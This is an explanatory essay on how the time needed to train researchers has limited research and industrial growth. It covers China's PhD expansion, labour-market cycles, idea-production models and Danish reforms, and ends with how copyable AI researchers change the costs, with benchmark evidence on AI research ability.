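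China awarded its first eighteen doctorates in 1983. *在读75万，存量120万，中国博士真的过剩吗？* (鲁, 2026), a magazine report on whether China has too many PhDs, gives the official counts for 2025. Universities admitted 201,600 doctoral students that year, up from 74,400 in 2015, and 112,900 graduated, almost twice the American number. Universities had admitted just over 110,000 in 2020, close to the number who graduated in 2025. If students keep finishing at about the same rate, China will award close to 200,000 doctorates a year around 2030, even if it adds no more places.

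Xinhua's *Ministry* (2022) reports that the number of supervisors in China also grew, from 298,000 in 2012 to 557,000 in 2021, a rate that doubles it in about ten years. The count includes people who supervise only master's students. The number of doctoral students grew at a similar pace, from about 300,000 in 2013 to the 612,500 that Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges* reports for 2023. It then rose another 23 percent in two years, to 753,600, so each supervisor may now have more students.

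Countries that start late can also have other countries train their first supervisors. About 10,000 Americans studied in Europe in the nineteenth century, and many of those who returned with doctorates became professors. In the 1990s American universities awarded about 24,000 doctorates to Chinese citizens. Some stayed in the United States, but those who went home could start training students there. The reproduction formula leaves out supervisors trained abroad, so it can understate how fast a latecomer's number of researchers can grow.

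### Why supply follows demand late

Students choose a subject when they enter university, but employers hire them years later, when demand may have changed. In the late 1950s, economists asked what a shortage of engineers meant in a market where salaries could rise. Kenneth Arrow and William Capron answered in 1959 that demand could shift faster than supply. Richard Freeman then argued that the delay between choosing a subject and being hired could produce repeated cycles of shortage and glut, as Freeman and Salzman recount in *Engineering in a Global Economy*. Economists call this a cobweb model, after the pattern it makes on a graph of supply and demand.

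Suppose the space programme raises engineers' starting salaries by 10 percent, and students assume that today's salaries will last. Suppose also that each 1 percent rise in salaries leads 0.8 percent more students to choose engineering, and that each 1 percent rise in the number of graduates lowers salaries by 1 percent.

| Graduating class | Extra graduates | Starting salary compared with the old level |
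|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 0% | +10% |
| Year 4 | +8% | +2% |
| Year 8 | +1.6% | +8.4% |
| Year 12 | +6.7% | +3.3% |
| Year 16 | +2.6% | +7.4% |

The first students to respond find that salaries have almost returned to the old level by the time they graduate. This discourages others from entering, so the next graduates are scarce and well paid. The swings gradually fade, and salaries settle about 5.6 percent above the old level. If students reacted more strongly, with each 1 percent rise in pay drawing 1.2 percent more of them, the swings would grow until something else stopped them.

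Jaewoo Ryoo and Sherwin Rosen challenged this account in *The Engineering Labor Market* (2004). They treated students as comparing whole careers rather than this year's starting salaries, and found that enrolment responded strongly to expected career earnings. They attributed engineering's booms and busts to changes in demand, such as those caused by defence spending, and argued that students forecast their prospects reasonably well. The two explanations are hard to separate. When a change in demand lasts for years, today's salary is a decent forecast, so students who look only at current salaries will often make the same choice as those who look ahead. Students also need four years to become engineers, however well they forecast.

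The American surplus of PhDs in the 1970s shows how much damage a delay can do in doctoral training. Federal research spending began to fall in 1969, after the moon landing and with the Vietnam War straining the budget. According to the National Academies, the number of doctorates grew by between 5.6 and 14.6 percent a year during 1960–70, and growth was fastest in 1970, after the cuts had started. The number did not peak until 1973, when universities had few openings in most fields. It fell to about 31,000 a year by the late 1970s and stayed there until 1985. The poor job market was one cause of the fall. Another was the end of draft deferments for most graduate students in 1968, which reduced men's enrolment.

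A university system that stops growing needs far fewer new academics. Suppose it has 100,000 professors, of whom 3 percent retire each year. If the number of professors is growing by 7 percent a year, universities hire 10,000 people annually, 3,000 to replace those who retire and 7,000 to fill new posts. If growth stops, they hire only the 3,000 replacements. Demand for new academics falls by 70 percent even though no university has dismissed anyone, and the graduate schools are still full of students who enrolled during the boom.

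Petroleum engineering shows how quickly supply can respond in a small field. After decades of little hiring, oil companies raised starting salaries in the early 2000s. According to a study by Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn that Freeman and Salzman summarise, the number of graduates began to rise within two to three years, and by 2012 it was five times its 2005–06 level. Two of the largest departments, at Texas A&M and the University of Texas at Austin, limited their growth because they feared that the jobs would disappear, but other universities took the students. The fear was reasonable, since oil prices fell by more than half between mid-2014 and early 2015, when many students who had enrolled during the boom were still at university.

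China may be heading for a surplus of its own. Media estimates that 鲁 cites put the number of academic jobs that open each year at about 35,000, less than a third of the number of new doctorates. But only about 0.12 percent of Chinese adults aged 25 or over had a doctorate in 2020, compared with 2.09 percent of Americans, and some companies struggle to hire PhDs. As with German chemists in 1925, a surplus of graduates for one kind of job can exist alongside a shortage for another. The construction machinery maker XCMG long had fewer than a hundred PhDs, while a provincial university in the same city attracted more than a thousand.

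### Does research money buy researchers or raise their pay?

If researchers take years to train, a government that suddenly spends more on research may mostly raise the pay of existing researchers. In Romer's equation, which assumes salaries are the only cost, research spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. If spending rises by 10 percent and the number of researchers cannot change, their pay must rise by 10 percent, and the country gets no additional research. One firm can then hire more scientists only by taking them from another.

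How many more researchers extra spending pays for depends on the supply elasticity, the percentage by which the number of researchers rises when their pay rises by 1 percent. With an elasticity of 1, a 10 percent increase in spending pays for about 5 percent more researchers at 5 percent higher pay, and with an elasticity of 4, about 8 percent more at 2 percent higher pay.

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, compared researchers' wages with changes in federal research spending. During the defence build-up of 1980–84, this spending rose by 11 percent as a share of the economy. Romer reports that, by Goolsbee's estimates, the increase raised physicists' wages by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' wages by 5 percent. Goolsbee concludes that economists who ignore the effect on wages may overestimate the effects of research policy by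 30 to 50 percent. The higher wages also raised costs for firms that received no federal money, so some of them presumably did less research.

These are short-run effects, and higher pay could still attract more students later. In the United States, much of the later response came from abroad. Between 1986 and 1995, annual doctorates in natural science and engineering rose from about 8,000 to 10,000 among US citizens and from 4,500 to 9,000 among foreigners. Undergraduate engineering degrees rose in the late 1980s, but by 1995 they were back at their 1981 level.

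Romer blames universities for much of this weak response. A university has a fixed number of professors in each subject and cannot easily move posts from history to engineering. When more students want to study science, the science departments can keep classes small by grading strictly, while departments with empty seats can grade generously. At 21 selective universities, 54 percent of students in second-level mathematics courses received an A or a B, compared with 80 percent in history and 85 percent in English. Among white students, 21 percent started college planning to major in natural science or engineering, but only 13 percent of graduates had majored in those fields.

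Students also had little information about jobs. Romer's assistant wrote to sixty leading graduate departments in science and engineering, posing as an applicant, and none of them told him what their graduates earned, even when he asked again. Seven out of ten business schools included salaries in their first reply. Romer thinks science departments had less reason to care, because they depended more on research grants than on tuition, and doctoral students helped with the research. Departments therefore took more students when grants increased, whether or not there were jobs for them. In the early 1980s American universities and colleges employed about 17,000 scientists and engineers who had earned a doctorate in the previous three years, and about half of them had faculty jobs. By 1995 there were 23,000, but still only about 8,500 had faculty jobs.

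Some of Romer's evidence has other explanations. Students may leave physics because they find they dislike it, and strict grading may reflect harder material. Petroleum engineering is a more direct counterexample, since universities expanded it quickly once students wanted to enroll. But it was a small specialty that mostly needed people with bachelor's degrees, so the example may not apply to doctorates. Freeman and Salzman also doubt that the United States was short of engineers, because about a third of its 70,000 to 75,000 engineering graduates a year took jobs outside engineering that they found more attractive. If so, an employer who offered better pay could hire some of them without waiting for universities to train more.

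Romer proposed paying universities about $10,000 for each additional science or engineering degree, and offering promising students $20,000 a year for three years of graduate study wherever they chose. Universities can expand faster than American ones did in the 1980s. In Britain, science and engineering degrees rose from 2.9 for every hundred 24-year-olds in 1975 to 8.5 by the late 1990s.

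## Did the time it takes to train researchers limit industrial growth?

Slow training could have limited industrial growth in three ways. It may have delayed inventions by slowing the response to new opportunities. It may have kept the number of researchers down, leaving technology less advanced at any given date. Or it may have capped the long-run growth rate, however great the demand for research.

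Training researchers certainly caused some delay, but this matters mainly when an opportunity comes as a surprise. If demand for engineers grows steadily, universities with a six-year course can expand six years in advance. A country may also already have suitable people trained for another purpose. German dye firms, for example, could hire from chemistry departments that had grown up to teach physicians and pharmacists.

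### An equation for new ideas

To estimate how much a delay or a shortage of researchers costs, economists use an idea production function, an equation linking the rate of technological progress to the number of researchers and the level of technology already reached. A common form is:

g = a · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, S is the number of researchers, A is the level of technology and a is a constant. Economists usually measure A by total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain.

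The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster technology grows when more people do research at the same time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), an essay on how AI could speed up research, sets it at 0.75. Doubling the number of researchers then raises the growth rate by 68 percent (2^0.75 = 1.68) rather than 100 percent, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. The essay sets it at 2.4, so if technology doubles and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 81 percent (2^−2.4 = 0.19).

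Such a high β fits the American record. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) estimated the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. This number has risen about twentyfold since 1930, while productivity growth has stayed level or fallen. Even with λ at 0.75, they found that the growth from a given research effort fell by 4.1 percent a year between 1930 and 2015, halving every 17 years.

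For technology to grow at a steady rate, the gain from having more researchers must exactly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, S^λ grows at λn. If technology grows at rate g, A^β grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives:

g = λn / β

If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, technology grows by 0.75 × 4 / 2.4 = 1.25 percent a year. If it grows by 8 percent, technology grows by 2.5 percent. If it stops growing, technology growth slows towards zero. The economy returns to the steady rate by itself, because when technology grows faster than this, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas outweighs the effect of adding researchers.

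Now suppose the number of researchers doubles once and then goes on growing by 4 percent a year. Technology's growth rate jumps from 1.25 to 2.1 percent, then gradually returns to 1.25 percent. Half of the extra growth is gone after about sixteen years, according to a formula in Charles Jones (2021), *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*. (Charles Jones is not the Benjamin Jones who studied the burden of knowledge.) Eventually technology is about 24 percent more advanced than it would have been without the doubling, since 2^(0.75/2.4) = 1.24. If training takes ten years, these gains come ten years later.

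| Years after the decision to double | Gain in technology if researchers start at once | Gain if they start after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 0% |
| 20 | 12% | 7% |
| 30 | 15% | 12% |
| 50 | 19% | 18% |
| 100 | 23% | 23% |
| Eventually | 24% | 24% |

A training lag therefore only postpones the gain from a single expansion. If a country makes every expansion ten years late, its technology grows at the same rate but is always ten years behind. At 1.25 percent growth, that makes it about 12 percent less advanced, which is a serious loss.

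The equation also gives a rough estimate of how much long training holds back technology. The eight-year delay that Benjamin Jones estimated for major innovators takes away about 19 percent of a career. If every researcher were delayed this long, technology would eventually be about 6 percent less advanced, or five years behind. The true loss is smaller, because people presumably learn something useful in that time.

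### Could training cap the growth rate?

The length of training does not appear in the formula for long-run growth, λn/β, so it can affect that growth only if it affects n, the growth rate of the number of researchers. Charles Jones argues that n equals population growth in the very long run, since the share of people doing research cannot rise above 100 percent. On his account, better schooling cannot replace population growth. Twenty years of education may make a researcher twice as productive as an untrained person, but if the next generation also gets twenty years, its researchers will be no more productive than the last generation's. For schooling alone to sustain growth, each generation would have to learn faster in proportion to what its parents knew, and Jones sees essentially no evidence of that.

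Industrial countries were far from this long-run position. Researchers were a tiny part of the population, so their number could grow faster than the population for a century or more, and during that time training could have limited industrial growth. If each supervisor trains two future supervisors and a generation lasts 25 years, the number of supervisors can grow by at most 2.8 percent a year. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, this limits technology growth to about 0.9 percent a year. If each supervisor trains five, the limits are 6.4 and 2.0 percent.

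Training time probably did not limit how fast American universities expanded doctoral education for most of the twentieth century. The yearly number of doctorates grew about twice as fast in the 1960s, when federal money was plentiful, as it had between 1900 and 1957. Universities could presumably have expanded faster before 1957 with more money, although they could not have kept up the pace of the 1960s without many more professors.

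### How reliable are the exponents?

Economists have published quite different values. The ratio λ/β in the table below determines both the steady growth rate and the eventual gain from doubling the number of researchers. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Charles Jones, 2002) instead estimates a single number that combines λ, β and the effect of ideas on output, and plays the same role as λ/β. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) fits a version of the equation with random fluctuations to the American data of Bloom and colleagues.

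| Source of the values | λ | β | Ratio | Growth of technology if researchers grow 4% a year | Eventual gain from one doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.31 | 1.25% | 24% |
| Bloom and colleagues | 1 | 3.1 | 0.32 | 1.3% | 25% |
| Erdil and colleagues | 1.33 | 5.42 | 0.25 | 1.0% | 19% |
| Jones (2002), high | – | – | 0.33 | 1.3% | 26% |
| Jones (2002), low | – | – | 0.05 | 0.2% | 4% |

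Most of the results are close together, but they mostly rely on similar American data and on the assumption that researchers drive productivity. Between 1948 and 2014 American productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research effort by 5.15 percent, so a rough version of the calculation divides the first rate by the second to get 0.27. The assumption matters because anything else that grew by about 5 percent a year would give about the same answer.

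Erdil and colleagues tested the assumption and found little support for it in these figures. Productivity and research effort both rose so steadily that 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate exponents as three independent observations would. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that λ is zero, in which case the number of researchers would make no difference. National totals alone therefore can't show that a shortage of researchers held back growth, though this doesn't mean researchers were useless. There is better evidence from individuals, such as the Finns who became engineers because they lived near a technical university.

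The value of λ may also be too low. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Ekerdt and Wu, who attribute about half of the apparent duplication to a decline in researchers' average ability as a larger share of people go into research. If so, a country that expands research by finding able people it had overlooked would gain more than the table shows.

The exponents also differ greatly between industries. With λ at 1, β is about 0.2 for computer chips and 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. Doubling the number of researchers would eventually raise yields by 10 to 12 percent but multiply the number of transistors on a chip by 32. The gain for chips would take far longer to arrive, because with a β of 0.2 a burst of growth can take a century or two to fade by half. Nobody has estimated β for dyes in 1880 or electric motors in 1890. If their β was closer to that of chips than to that of corn, a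 shortage of trained people in those fields did much more harm than the figures for the whole economy suggest.

### Schooling and research in American growth

Charles Jones made the best-known case that trained people mattered for growth, using growth accounting. He divides American growth among its sources by multiplying the increase in each source by its estimated effect. Between 1950 and 1993, for example, the average schooling of American adults rose from about 8.5 to 12.5 years. Studies of wages suggest that each year of school makes a worker about 7 percent more productive, so four more years add about 28 percent to productivity, or 0.6 percent a year.

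To measure research, Jones counted scientists and engineers in the United States, Japan, West Germany, France and Britain, because ideas from any of these countries could raise American productivity. Their number grew by 4.8 percent a year. About 1.2 percentage points of this came from growth in the labour force, and the other 3.6 from the rising share of workers who did research.

| Source of growth in American output per hour, 1950–93 | Percentage points a year | Share of growth |
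|---|---|---|
| Longer schooling | 0.63 | 32% |
| Larger share of workers in research, five countries | 0.97 | 49% |
| Larger labour force, five countries | 0.32 | 16% |
| More intensive use of capital | 0.09 | 4% |
| Workers moving out of production | −0.01 | −1% |
| Total | 2.00 | 100% |

On these figures, American growth would eventually have been about half as fast if the share of workers in research had stayed at its 1950 level. Schooling and research could not keep expanding forever, but growth did not slow noticeably while they did. American income per person had grown at about 1.8 percent a year for 125 years, so the economy appeared to be in its long-run steady state. Jones argues that schooling and research happened to expand steadily enough to keep growth constant and well above its long-run rate.

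In Jones's 2021 version, which covers the years since the 1950s, income per person again grows 2 percent a year. Education contributes 0.5 points, the rising share of people in research 0.7, population growth 0.3 and the rising share of people with jobs 0.2. Jones attributes the remaining 0.3 points to better use of existing talent, especially as discrimination against women and Black Americans declined, though he says this number is very uncertain. If it is about right, part of the apparent shortage of trainable people came from excluding them from the work. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (Fernald and Jones, 2014) also attributes more than three-quarters of growth since 1950 to education and research, but it uses the same kind of model, so it provides little independent support.

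The figure for research is much weaker evidence than the figure for schooling. Jones could use wage studies to estimate what a year of school is worth, but he had nothing similar for a researcher. In the table he chose the effect of research so that the contributions would add up to 100 percent. Any growth that came from better management or cheaper oil would therefore be credited to researchers. He reports that if a quarter of growth came from outside the model, schooling and research would still account for at least 60 percent, but this calculation again assumes that researchers produced the rest.

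The accounting also cannot show why the share of workers in research rose. Universities may have trained more people who then found something to invent, or firms and governments may have wanted more research, and universities trained people to do it. Slow training limited growth only if there were money and jobs for more researchers than had been trained. Jones's figures start in 1950, long after the dye industry and the first electrical companies began.

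### Denmark doubles its doctoral places

Denmark's reform comes closer to testing whether training places were scarce. From 2002 the government required universities to admit more doctoral students, and the yearly intake rose from about 1,200 to about 2,400 by 2012. In *Tapping into Talent*, Akcigit, Pearce and Prato (2024) linked individual Danes' records to their fathers' incomes, their European patents and, for about 500,000 men, their scores on the intelligence test that conscripts take at 18.

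In the Danish data, 9.8 percent of doctoral graduates had a patent, compared with 0.7 percent of college graduates. But doctoral students also tended to have high test scores before they started. The chance of entering a doctoral programme was about 0.5 percent for a man with a median score and 6 to 7 percent for one in the top 1 percent. When the number of places doubled, the average new student's test score fell from about the 83rd percentile to the 77th. The larger classes produced more patents in total, but fewer per graduate.

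So the extra places seem to have added to invention, with diminishing returns. It is hard to tell how much, because places increased across the whole country at once and the government was also funding firms' research and students' doctorates. Akcigit and colleagues therefore built a model of the economy, fitted it to Danish data from before the reform and used it to compare the policies. The model correctly predicted the fall in test scores, which they had not used to fit it. In the model, they then spent the same amount, about 0.25 percent of national income a year, on each policy in turn.

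| Use of the money | Long-run rise in innovation | Average test percentile of doctoral students (83 before) |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to doctoral students | 9.6% | 87 |
| Subsidies for research | 6.4% | 84 |
| More doctoral places | 3.8% | 78 |

These are percentages of the growth rate, so a 9.6 percent rise means growth of about 1.1 percent a year instead of 1.0. More places helped least because universities had to fill them with less able students. Grants helped most because, in the model, many talented people wanted to do research but could not afford the training. There were an estimated two such people for every researcher. With a budget of 1 percent of national income, the best policy is to spend nothing on extra places.

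The estimated number of people who could not afford a doctorate seems high, since Danish doctoral students earn about 74 percent as much as comparable people who are not studying. Akcigit and colleagues inferred who could pay from how unequal fathers' incomes were and how closely those incomes correlated with sons' test scores. They assumed that everyone could have afforded a doctorate if incomes had been equal. Money is also clearly not the only obstacle. Among men who scored in the top 1 percent on the test and whose fathers were among the richest 5 percent, about 90 percent did not enter a doctoral programme.

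The model supports the claim that training delays growth. Research subsidies work soonest, because existing researchers can buy more equipment. Grants for students overtake them after nine years, and each of the education policies takes more than ten years to produce half of its full effect. (Costa, in *Unlocking Growth*, a summary from Prato's university, gives nine years as the time to full effect, which is too short.)

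The model of Akcigit and colleagues offers much less support for the claim that training capped the growth rate, because that result follows from the assumption that more researchers raise the growth rate permanently. If β is above zero, the extra growth fades. Denmark's growth in the model also depends only on Danish ideas. Charles Jones warns against applying growth models to single countries in this way, since small countries get most of their new technology from abroad.

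### Trained people without research to do

Capable graduates often did not find research to do, which suggests that training was not the main limit at those times. German chemists took jobs in Britain because there were too few in Germany, and American universities in the 1970s trained far more PhDs than they could hire. In these cases another graduate would have added little research, at least for a while.

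However, a surplus of graduates does not prove that the training lag was harmless, because the lag helped cause the American surplus. Unemployed graduates may also have the wrong specialty, as many of the German chemists looking for work in 1925 did.

American research after the Second World War seems to have depended more on funding than on the number of graduates. Charles Jones's figures show a large bulge in the share of American workers in research between 1955 and 1975, which he links to the space programme and the defence build-up. The share rose while the government was funding these programmes and fell when it cut back, even though universities were awarding more doctorates than ever in the early 1970s. Outside defence and space, research spending rose more steadily as a share of the economy.

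Official counts of researchers also leave out many inventors who lacked the usual training. The American definition of research covers work that requires the equivalent of a four-year college degree. Jones notes that this definition probably excluded the early work of Steve Jobs and Bill Gates. In a field as new as personal computers, people could start inventing without first training at a university, much as British mechanics had done.

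### The Soviet Union's engineers

By the 1980s, Soviet institutes were graduating several times as many engineers a year as American universities. Yet Soviet economic growth had been slowing since the 1950s, and most Western estimates for the 1970s and 1980s show productivity growing very slowly or not at all.

Soviet factory managers had little to gain from new technology. They earned bonuses for meeting the year's production plan, and installing a new process meant stopping the machines. If the process worked, planners could raise the next year's target. Factories usually had no competitors, so they didn't risk losing customers by refusing a better process, as Western firms did. Many engineers also worked in research institutes separate from the factories, where they had little chance to learn what a factory needed or to see a design through to production.

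The Soviet comparison has limits. Soviet statistics counted as engineers many people whose Western counterparts would have been technicians or foremen. Much of the best talent worked on weapons and spacecraft, which were often excellent but did little for civilian productivity. The economy also slowed for reasons unrelated to research, such as falling returns from adding machinery to old factories. The Soviet case therefore shows that a large number of engineers is not enough to sustain growth, but it provides little evidence of how much more the same engineers could have invented in firms that wanted their ideas.

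### What was scarce, and where?

Pay and vacancies can help show whether trained people or jobs were scarce. If there are too few trained people, employers raise pay, leave posts empty or recruit abroad. If there are too few jobs, graduates accept worse pay, emigrate or leave the field. Wages can mislead, however, because a rise in pay like the one American researchers had in the early 1980s may reflect a shortage that lasts only until more students graduate.

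| Place and period | Probably scarcest | Main sign |
|---|---|---|
| German dye industry, 1860s | Jobs for chemists | Chemists went to work in Britain |
| American engineering, 1870s | Students and employers | New colleges had about 80 engineering students each |
| American dye industry, before 1914 | Organic chemists | Firms relied on people trained abroad |
| United States, around 1960 | Research money, then graduates | Doctorates tripled, several years after funding rose |
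| United States, 1970s | Research jobs | Universities had few openings for new PhDs |
| Soviet Union, 1970s and 1980s | Reasons to adopt inventions | Many engineers, little productivity growth |
| Denmark, after 2002 | Able students willing and able to train | Test scores fell as places doubled |

Whether training time limited industrial growth depended on the country and decade. Trained people were most often scarce in new, specialised fields that workshops could not teach, such as organic chemistry, and in the years just after demand jumped. In older fields such as machine building, firms could promote craftsmen or hire engineers who had taken shorter courses. Migration also made the limit less strict than a country's own graduation figures suggest, since one country could have a shortage while another had a surplus.

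In some cases, the shortage of trained researchers and the shortage of research jobs caused each other, so it makes little sense to ask which was greater. In Britain after 1865, a larger university department would have produced organic chemists without jobs, and a dye firm that wanted to build a research laboratory would have struggled to staff it. Germany avoided this problem partly by luck, because it had the chemists before it had the jobs.

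## What changes when a trained researcher can be copied?

When Hofmann left London in 1865, British dye firms lost the man who had trained most of their chemists, and they took years to find another source. A firm that relied on a copyable AI researcher, a system that can do a researcher's work and be copied without training each copy, would not have this problem. If it needed another researcher, it could start one the same day, provided it had a computer to run it on.

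### From one training run to many copies

An AI company trains a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input, until its responses are good enough. Training the largest models takes enormous amounts of computing power. The company stores the parameters as a file. To run a copy, an operator loads the file onto suitable chips and gives the copy a task and any papers, data and instructions it needs. Two copies start out identical but diverge as they read different things and try different experiments.

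A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A connection of ten gigabits a second can send a copy in under half an hour.

A company can also copy what a system has learned while working, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues point out in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond human level. Suppose one copy has spent a week studying a failed experiment. The operator can save its memory and start fifty copies from there, each to test a different explanation, whereas a professor with one well-prepared doctoral student cannot duplicate that student. The operator can also stop the unpromising copies and resume them months later.

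Each running copy still needs chips and electricity, so the number of AI researchers depends on how much computing power is available for them.

### What each copy costs

A human researcher costs the training plus the salary, and a second one costs the same again. With AI, the company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all the copies. If training costs F, the number of copies is N and running one copy costs c, then:

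cost per copy = F/N + c

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model costs $1 billion to train and is replaced by a better one after a year, and that running a copy for long enough to do a year of human research costs $100,000. Suppose also that a human researcher costs $600,000 to train, or $20,000 a year over a thirty-year career, and $180,000 a year to employ. The human then costs $200,000 a year.

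| Number of researchers | Cost per AI copy | Total for AI copies | Total for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $1,100,000 | $1.1 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 10,000 | $200,000 | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 100,000 | $110,000 | $11 billion | $20 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $101,000 | $101 billion | $200 billion |

Copies are cheaper than humans only above 10,000 researchers, and as their number grows, the cost of training soon hardly matters. The running cost, c, matters at any scale. If it were $300,000, copies would cost more than humans however many there were, although a company in a hurry might still want them.

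Running costs vary a lot. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments and found that the best model cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt as the human experts. But *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. At that rate, 250 working days would cost $5.75 million. One person may be running many agents at once, so this is not the cost of a single copy, but it shows that a large team of copies can be expensive.

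Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a fixed score on standard AI tests has fallen by a factor of five to thirteen a year since 2023. They use a more cautious factor of four for the underlying computing cost. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Companies might save less, because they may want newer models that need more computing power, especially if their competitors use them.

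### Copying people and copying AI

People worked out the consequences of copying before any AI system could do much research. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines scanning human brains in fine detail and running the scans as computer programs. An employer could train one emulated worker and copy it many times, so it would make sense to spend a great deal on finding and training the best. Hanson expects most emulations to descend from a few very productive people. Because copies could compete for every job, he also expects wages to fall close to the cost of the hardware, which is roughly c in the formula above.

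In *The Duplicator*, Karnofsky imagines a machine, taken from a comic strip, that instantly copies anyone who walks in. A biological clone would start as a baby and need decades to grow up and be educated, but this machine produces a second adult with the same knowledge. His example of a researcher is Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for her work on the gene-editing method CRISPR. Some copies of her could follow up the ideas she has no time for, and others could learn physics or computer science and then work with the copies who had stayed in biology. He thinks much of today's economy revolves around making the most of a few people who are hard to replace, and that copying would remove this bottleneck.

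Hanson and Karnofsky both imagine copying a fully trained expert, including skills the expert could never write down. An AI company can copy only the system it has managed to train, so their arguments apply to AI to the extent that this system can do an expert's work.

Genewein and colleagues apply the argument to AI. They use an estimate by Bloom and colleagues that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. Training that many more people is slow and expensive. The number of American doctorates doubled about every ten years until 1970, and at that pace an eighteenfold increase takes 42 years. But a company that already had a good artificial researcher in this field could probably run about twenty times as many copies of it within hours by taking computing power from other work, or within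 weeks by installing new chips.

The estimate of hours applies to only one field at a time. Chip design can expand by taking computing power from drug research, but the two fields cannot both expand by taking it from each other. New chips ease this limit much faster than universities can train scientists, though someone still has to make the chips and supply the electricity.

### Why tenfold computing power does not mean tenfold researchers

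Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, grows about tenfold a year. They multiply three yearly factors:

- 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys
- 2.5 for spending on hardware
- 3 for algorithms, which need about a third as much computing each year to reach the same performance

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. They call this conservative but stress that each factor is uncertain.

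If effective computing power grows tenfold a year, the number of AI researchers may grow more slowly. Companies also use computing power to train new models, serve customers and run experiments, and new models may need more of it per copy. For example, a company that runs 10,000 AI researchers could in principle run 100,000 copies of the same model after a year of such growth, or 25,000 copies of a new model that needs four times as much computing power per copy. It may well prefer fewer and better researchers.

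The factor of 2.5 also comes from spending more money. Genewein and colleagues say that after a little more than a year of tenfold annual growth, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost, but they add that this calculation should leave out the growth in spending. Without it, growth is 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times a year, and an eighteenfold increase takes about 1.9 years, still far less than the 42 years for doctorates.

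The number of copies is also a poor measure of how much they discover. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) warns against reading the figure in its title as a threefold speed-up. The figure measures how long the agents ran, including any time spent on experiments that failed.

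### How good is the original?

If an AI system cannot choose a good research problem, neither can its copies. Most evidence on how well AI systems do research comes from tests on AI research, where experiments are programs and results arrive quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original results, mostly from software tasks with checkable answers, the best models' horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities needed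 for AI research are also getting harder to measure. A model with a ten-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person ten hours, so a person or another program has to identify the failures.

The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but plausible errors in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for AI systems than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

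METR's results are weaker on tasks that require judgment, which long tasks do not necessarily require. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. However, they rated the newer models as borderline acceptable at the task, while models a year earlier had been clearly below an acceptable standard. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

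Jaffe and Sherburn tested a narrower kind of judgment, the ability to choose experiments and interpret the results. They wrote eight new AI research problems, such as selecting training data, and recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. Each person or model proposed experiments, and the same AI programmer carried them out, so programming skill made no difference. Everyone had at most 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip per problem.

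The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each problem. If the expert needed all 40 hours to reach a score, the model would typically reach it in about 17. The uncertainty range is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model might be only slightly more efficient than the experts. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months. The models' speed at reaching a good answer is therefore improving faster than the quality of their best answers. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems, which gave quick feedback and were easy to check, so neither the experts nor the models had to find a problem to work on.

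Choosing the problem seems to be harder for AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. Experienced researchers had clear preferences on all the pairs, and Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and another human researcher would agree about 77 percent of the time.

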